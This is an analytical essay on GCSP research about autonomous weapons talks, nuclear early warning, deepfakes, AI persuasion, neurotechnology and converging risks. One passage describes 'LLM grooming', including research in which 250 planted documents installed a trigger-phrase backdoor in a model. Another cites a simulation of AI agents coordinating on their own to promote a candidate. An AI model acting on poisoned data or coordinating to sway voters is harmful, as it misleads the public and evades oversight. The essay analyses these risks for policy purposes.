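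Officers have good reason to doubt a warning of nuclear attack. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of five American missiles and correctly judged it to be false. In 2024 GCSP described a tendency to trust machines, which would be especially dangerous in his position. An officer might not question a program that had been right about thousands of routine matters, even though its makers would have had no real nuclear attacks to train it on.

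In their 2025 article, Rickli and Vllasi compare such risks with "flash crashes" in automated trading, when programs react to one another and prices collapse before people can step in. During the US crash of May 2010, a futures exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. No similar authority could pause two hostile armies. The comparison is limited, however, because trading firms connect their programs directly to the market, whereas a government can keep its software disconnected from the launch of nuclear weapons.

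Some governments have promised to do roughly that. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers the final decision but does not limit how much AI may shape the information used to make it. A president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning might have no more real control than the Patriot crew had.

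GCSP and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, also run a dialogue on nuclear risk among experts from the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The experts can try out ideas that officials are not ready to propose, but they cannot commit their governments. The dialogue also does not include India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. By the arithmetic above, better detection most threatens countries with few launchers.

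### The decisions of 2026

The GGE met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had been revising a draft since 2024. Varella (2026) describes the March session's discussion of the draft in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70.

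On 4 September the GGE adopted its final report by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch said the agreed elements include a definition of autonomous weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. But Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In August the ICRC had complained that the July draft lacked a ban on targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), thought the report understated the progress made but considered it sufficient for negotiations to begin.

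The agreed definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari called it a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording may be looser. Sari argues that when different sensors in a network feed a weapon at different times, it may be impossible to say in advance which of them belong to the autonomous weapon. It may be just as hard to say which person in such a network is supposed to be in control.

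Russia accepted the report and agrees that human control matters, but it told the United Nations meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Under that approach, a government could decide that a 20-second check is enough, and "nominal human control" would satisfy the rule.

The members then met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding ban, according to the press summary reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

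In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that a clear majority first backed a legally binding protocol by 2028. In the last hours, the protocol became "an instrument", and the question of whether it would be binding was left for later. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead, and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

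The members therefore agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus by 2028, without settling whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might seem to fall short. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

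### The 2024 advice after the Geneva decision

GCSP's advice has so far not achieved its stated goal. In its submission, GCSP quoted a call by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC for a binding treaty by 2026, and named the GGE as the most realistic way to get one. The year is ending without even a commitment to negotiate. Still, the GGE achieved more than might have been expected from its record in 2024. It produced an agreed text on human control that Russia and the United States did not block, and negotiators in any forum can now start from it.

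GCSP's warning about a parallel process is harder to judge. The General Assembly held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, and the GGE still reached consensus the following year. Those talks evidently did not undermine the Geneva process, though full treaty negotiations might have.

The advice to wait made more sense in 2024, when the GGE's mandate was due to end within about two years. The November decision has extended the work to 2028, and the members can extend it again. If supporters of a treaty always wait for the Geneva talks to finish, any state that opposes a treaty can delay it by prolonging them. Russia already says that taking the matter to other forums would be counterproductive.

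GCSP expected states to turn to the General Assembly if the GGE could not agree on a binding instrument. Supporters of a treaty could reasonably say that the GGE has now failed to agree, or they could treat 2028 as the final deadline. A treaty from the Assembly would probably start without Russia and the United States, but little in the November talks suggested that two more years in Geneva would persuade either country to accept a binding treaty.

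## Disinformation, brain technology and terrorism: the 2025 article on converging risks

In their 2025 article on the weaponization of emerging technologies, Rickli and Vllasi deal mostly with dangers outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would bind governments and cover only weapons. These dangers are faked videos, devices that alter brain activity, engineered diseases, and companies or terrorists able to do harm on a scale that once only states could. They think governments need a different way of analysing these dangers and a different definition of the worst ones.

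### From threats to risks

Security analysts traditionally look for threats by asking which actors, usually states, have the capability and intent to do harm. Rickli and Vllasi want them to look for risks, which means starting from the harm and asking how likely it is, how many people it would affect and how badly. Their best example is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed computers around the world and cost the largest American companies more than $5.4 billion. Analysts looking for threats had no reason to examine CrowdStrike, which intended no harm, but analysts looking for risks might have noticed how many airlines, banks and hospitals ran the same program.

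The older method of assessing capability and intention still works for older dangers. American intelligence foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine by watching its troops and learning its plans. Searching widely for risks also has the drawback of encouraging the "securitised" politics that Krieg and Rickli had linked to surrogate warfare, because each additional thing that analysts call a risk gives governments another reason to act.

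Some researchers define the worst risks by death toll. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 million deaths. Rickli and Vllasi ask whether a disaster that kills 99 million people would then not count, and propose judging risks by their effect on essential functions instead. A person must eat, drink, breathe and sleep, and organisations and societies also have functions they cannot survive without. An existential risk destroys these functions, while a catastrophic risk disrupts them without ending the person, organisation or society.

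Some real cases support the functional test. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, and most estimates for Covid-19 are below 30 million, so neither reaches the death threshold. Both overwhelmed hospitals and closed schools, so the functional test counts them as catastrophes, which seems right. But the CrowdStrike outage also grounded flights and delayed operations, and few people would put it in the same class as a pandemic. The functional test would miss smoking, which killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century without stopping any state from functioning. To separate these cases, the test needs a rule on how widely and for how long a function must fail. That rule would face the same objection as the death threshold, because a 30-day minimum would exclude a failure of 29 days just as the death threshold excludes an event that kills 99 million people.

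The test also depends on whose functions are at stake, so bankruptcy is existential for a company. The article also uses the usual definition, in which an existential catastrophe wipes out intelligent life or permanently cripples it, and a reader could easily confuse the two. The functional test is a good way to decide what to protect, such as which parts of a hospital need generators, but a poor way to rank disasters.

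### Deepfakes in the war in Ukraine

Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. Rickli and Vllasi treat it as part of cognitive warfare, the effort to control how people think in order to change how they act. They accept that persuasion is as old as war, but say precision at scale is new. Leaflets dropped from an aircraft all carry the same message, whereas a language model can write a different one for each of a million readers and answer their replies.

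The war in Ukraine provided an early test of deepfakes, fake recordings of real people made with AI. In one video, President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The video dates from March 2022, a year earlier than Rickli and Mantellassi state. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) records that hackers broke into a broadcast of the television channel Ukraine 24 on 16 March 2022, and *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war* (Holroyd and Olorunselu, 2022) described the video at the time.

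The 2024 study says that Ukraine "then retaliated" with a deepfake of Vladimir Putin in June 2023, almost fifteen months after the fake Zelensky. Another fake Putin, who announced Russia's surrender, had appeared on the same day as the fake Zelensky and looks more like a reply. The June 2023 deepfake declared martial law on television and radio in Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov, according to Semafor. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Faked Putin TV Speech of Attack on Russia, Kremlin Says* (2023) found no indication of who was responsible. Ukraine is an obvious suspect, but the study presents its responsibility as a fact.

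The Zelensky video failed. Fortune (2022) described his head as crudely planted on a motionless body. Ukraine's land forces had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might come, and Zelensky quickly posted a denial. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness attributed the failure to both the poor quality and the warning. One case is not enough to tell which mattered more, and this is important now that anyone can make a convincing fake. Warnings and quick denials should still work for a president whom everyone knows and can see. They would help less against a fake call in a battalion commander's voice, which might need to fool one officer for only ten minutes.

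### How far AI changes minds

In GCSP's *Enhancing Cognitive Security and Societal Resilience to Counter Cognitive Warfare* (2025), Rickli and his colleague Tobias Knappe call the misuse of information a new kind of WMD, a weapon of "mass disinformation". Their main example is Romania, where Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 after a sudden rise on TikTok. Declassified intelligence suggested Russian interference, which Russia denies, and the constitutional court annulled the result. The case shows that suspected manipulation can lead a court to annul an election, although nobody has established how many Romanians voted for Georgescu because of fake accounts.

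Experiments give a better idea of the effect on beliefs. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, writing in *Science* in December 2025, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, which tended to become less accurate as the models became more persuasive. In *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues reported that talking with a chatbot moved opposing voters by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale before the American election of 2024, and by about 10 points before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025.

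These effects are large for political persuasion, and they support Rickli and Vllasi's point about scale, because one model can hold a million such conversations. The evidence for precision is mixed. In a 2025 experiment with 900 people, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 argued better than humans did when it knew the age, politics and similar details of the person it was debating, but the much larger British study found little benefit from personal details. The volunteers in all these studies had also agreed to a conversation, whereas a propagandist must first get someone's attention. AI can also correct beliefs. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months.

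In *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, Rickli and Knappe extend the argument to groups of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision. They call the danger "not hypothetical" and cite a University of Southern California simulation in which 500 agents coordinated by themselves to promote a candidate. The simulation is good evidence that agents can coordinate, but it cannot show whether real voters would follow them.

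Rickli and Knappe make a more original point when they argue that disinformation can also target machines. A propagandist can fill the web with false articles in the hope that AI companies will train their models on them, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". They cite research in which 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. Making a model repeat a lie about Ukraine is harder, because its training data also includes many accurate pages on the subject.

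Rickli and Mantellassi describe the real case of Portal Kombat, a Russian network of at least 193 websites that French investigators exposed. When Maxim Alyukov and colleagues questioned four chatbots in 2025 about claims the network had spread, only about 5% of the answers repeated the disinformation. Most of those answers concerned obscure subjects on which reliable sources had published little. Rickli and Knappe also mention these "data voids", which the evidence so far suggests are the bigger weakness. It also suggests that publishing accurate information about obscure claims early would be an easy remedy.

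The comparison with weapons of mass destruction goes too far, because a warning can weaken disinformation but doesn't stop a nuclear bomb from killing people. GCSP itself recommends teaching children to check sources, as Finland does from primary school, and cites a study in which three minutes of training showed signs of working. It hopes that such resilience will deter attackers by convincing them they will fail, but this is doubtful when an attempt costs almost nothing. Ukraine's warning in March 2022 helped to defeat the fake video but did not prevent its release.

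### The brain as a sixth domain of war

*Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (Andrew, 2025) defines neurotechnologies as technologies that measure, analyse or alter the activity of the nervous system. Armed forces usually count five domains of war: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Rickli and Vllasi argue that military neurotechnology will add the human brain as a sixth.

Rickli and Vllasi argue that "mind writing" would be the first technology to change the nature of war, though they call it still technologically distant. Military theorists distinguish war's nature, meaning what makes it war at all, from its character, meaning how people fight. Gunpowder and aircraft changed only its character. Clausewitz defined war as an act of force to compel the enemy to do our will, but if a device could change what the enemy wants, nobody would need force.

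Present devices are far more limited. Chavarriaga, Rickli and Mantellassi (2023), in *Neurotechnologies*, report that more than 700,000 people use cochlear implants, which restore hearing with electrical pulses. Electrodes deep in the brain relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and electrical stimulation can temporarily improve memory and attention. Brain-computer interfaces, which use AI to turn brain signals into commands for a prosthetic arm or a computer, were still at the research stage in 2023. Neuralink first implanted one in a person in January 2024. Some patients with deep electrodes have had personality changes, which shows that a device can alter a mind. But these changes were unintended side effects, far short of the control needed to make a general surrender.

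Rickli and Vllasi consider mind reading much closer, "within reach of military applications". They cite software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from a brain scan. To train the software on each person's brain responses, volunteers had spent many hours in a scanner looking at thousands of pictures. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, who decoded the gist of stories from scans in 2023, found that volunteers could defeat the decoder by thinking about something else. Later work has cut the training time considerably, but a prisoner under interrogation would have strong reasons not to cooperate.

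Mind writing also has a problem of access. Implanting electrodes in an enemy requires physical control of that person, which already takes force. An attacker could avoid this by hacking brain devices that millions of people had bought for their own purposes, but that would take a mass market. Meta gave up its research on brain interfaces in 2021 because it thought that market was too far off. If such hacking did become possible, a state that could get its way without force would have a substitute for war, which is a bigger change than a sixth domain of warfare.

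Chavarriaga and colleagues list nearer-term military uses: exoskeletons that soldiers control by thought, devices that sharpen attention or steady emotions, and closer work with robots. These would all change the character of war. A later chapter by Rickli, Knappe and colleagues (2026), in *The Brain as a Battlefield*, is also more restrained than the 2025 article. It describes military neurotechnology as being at an even earlier stage than the civilian kind and leaves open whether its benefits will outweigh its drawbacks.

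The technology is still at an early stage, which leaves time to make rules. Chavarriaga and colleagues recommend tracking the field closely, combining laws with technical standards, negotiating globally, informing the public, and coordinating with the rules on AI, privacy and biological weapons. They use Chile to show how difficult regulation is. Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity, and critics replied that a strict right to "mental integrity" might prevent brain surgery. But regulation has already had some effect on consumer devices. In 2023 Chile's supreme court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data its headset had collected from a former senator.

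International work has also focused mostly on protecting patients and consumers. UNESCO adopted a non-binding standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, and the UN Human Rights Council has asked for guidelines on applying existing rights, as GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* describes. The UN's disarmament research institute addresses security in *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (Grand-Clément, He and colleagues, 2026), a report that Mantellassi helped to draft. But Chavarriaga and colleagues expect major powers to hesitate to give up military uses for fear of falling behind. The same reluctance has slowed talks on autonomous weapons.

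### Terrorists, companies and combined technologies

Rickli and Christina Liang wrote about terrorists' use of new technology in a chapter of *The Routledge Companion to Terrorism Studies* (2024). In the 2025 article, Rickli and Vllasi call Islamic State the first organisation to understand how to weaponise social media, because it combined videos of executions with platforms that spread shocking material quickly. That claim is debatable, since the Somali group al-Shabaab had already posted a running commentary on Twitter during its 2013 attack on a Nairobi shopping centre. Islamic State's success also depended on companies that could withdraw their services. Twitter suspended 360,000 accounts for promoting terrorism between mid-2015 and August 2016. This supports the article's point that security policy often overlooks technology companies, although their decisions can matter as much as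 a government's.

The article's figures on crime are much weaker. It compares a projected $10 trillion in worldwide losses from cybercrime in 2025 with the $5.4 trillion that the US government spent on the war on terror over two decades, but losses across the whole world aren't comparable to one government's spending. The $10 trillion projection is also hard to believe, because it would be almost a tenth of the world's annual output.

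Rickli and Vllasi argue that the danger grows when technologies combine. In one of their examples, a virtual reality headset shows the user a scene, a brain sensor records the emotional response, and software could use that response to choose the next scene. Neither the headset nor the sensor could do this alone. Social media companies already do something similar with clicks and viewing time, so the extra danger depends on how much more a brain signal reveals.

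Combining technologies can greatly increase the chance of a successful attack. Suppose an attack has four steps and a small group has a 10% chance of succeeding at each. It will complete all four, on average, once in 10,000 attempts. If new tools double its chance at every step, it will succeed 16 times in 10,000. But if one step stays impossible, the group cannot succeed, however much its chances at the other steps improve. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks killed nobody. AI may now supply some of the missing skill. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training to make biological weapons. The argument about convergence is therefore sound, but it is most useful when applied to the steps that are still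 hard.

Rickli and Vllasi wrongly claim in the article that natural pathogens "are either lethal or viral but cannot be both", arguing that they would kill the host before spreading. Smallpox killed about three in ten of those it infected and spread easily from person to person. Its victims usually lived for a week or more after becoming infectious, which gave the virus time to spread. It caused some 300 million deaths in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. HIV kills almost everyone who goes untreated, but takes about ten years to do so. The theory of virulence that the article cites describes a trade-off between killing and spreading, which allows for diseases that do a good deal of both.

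The mistake makes engineered diseases look like a wholly new category and natural ones look safer than they are. Engineering is still a concern once the mistake is corrected, since people might make a pathogen worse than anything in nature. But the same monitoring and vaccines would protect against both kinds, so a government can fund them without knowing which kind is coming.

### The Polymath Initiative

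Rickli's own remedy for gaps between disciplines is the Polymath Initiative. It began in December 2021, with money from the Didier and Martine Primat Foundation, to counter what GCSP's *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2021) calls "silo thinking". The Initiative appoints scientists as fellows. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, the first three worked on synthetic biology, AI and neuroscience, and included Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Another group spoke about the convergence of the three fields at REAIM, an international summit on military AI, in 2024. GESDA's *Day 3* describes a 2025 exercise in which scientists and policymakers swapped roles to debate autonomous weapons.

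The Initiative's record includes publications as well as events. Chavarriaga was a fellow when he wrote the neurotechnology paper with Rickli and Mantellassi, and GCSP published a paper by Esvelt on preparing for engineered pandemics. These papers show that scientists took part and wrote for policymakers, but not that any government changed a decision as a result, which would be harder for any organisation of this kind to prove. The Initiative has had biologists among its fellows since it began, and any of them could have corrected its director's sentence about lethal pathogens.
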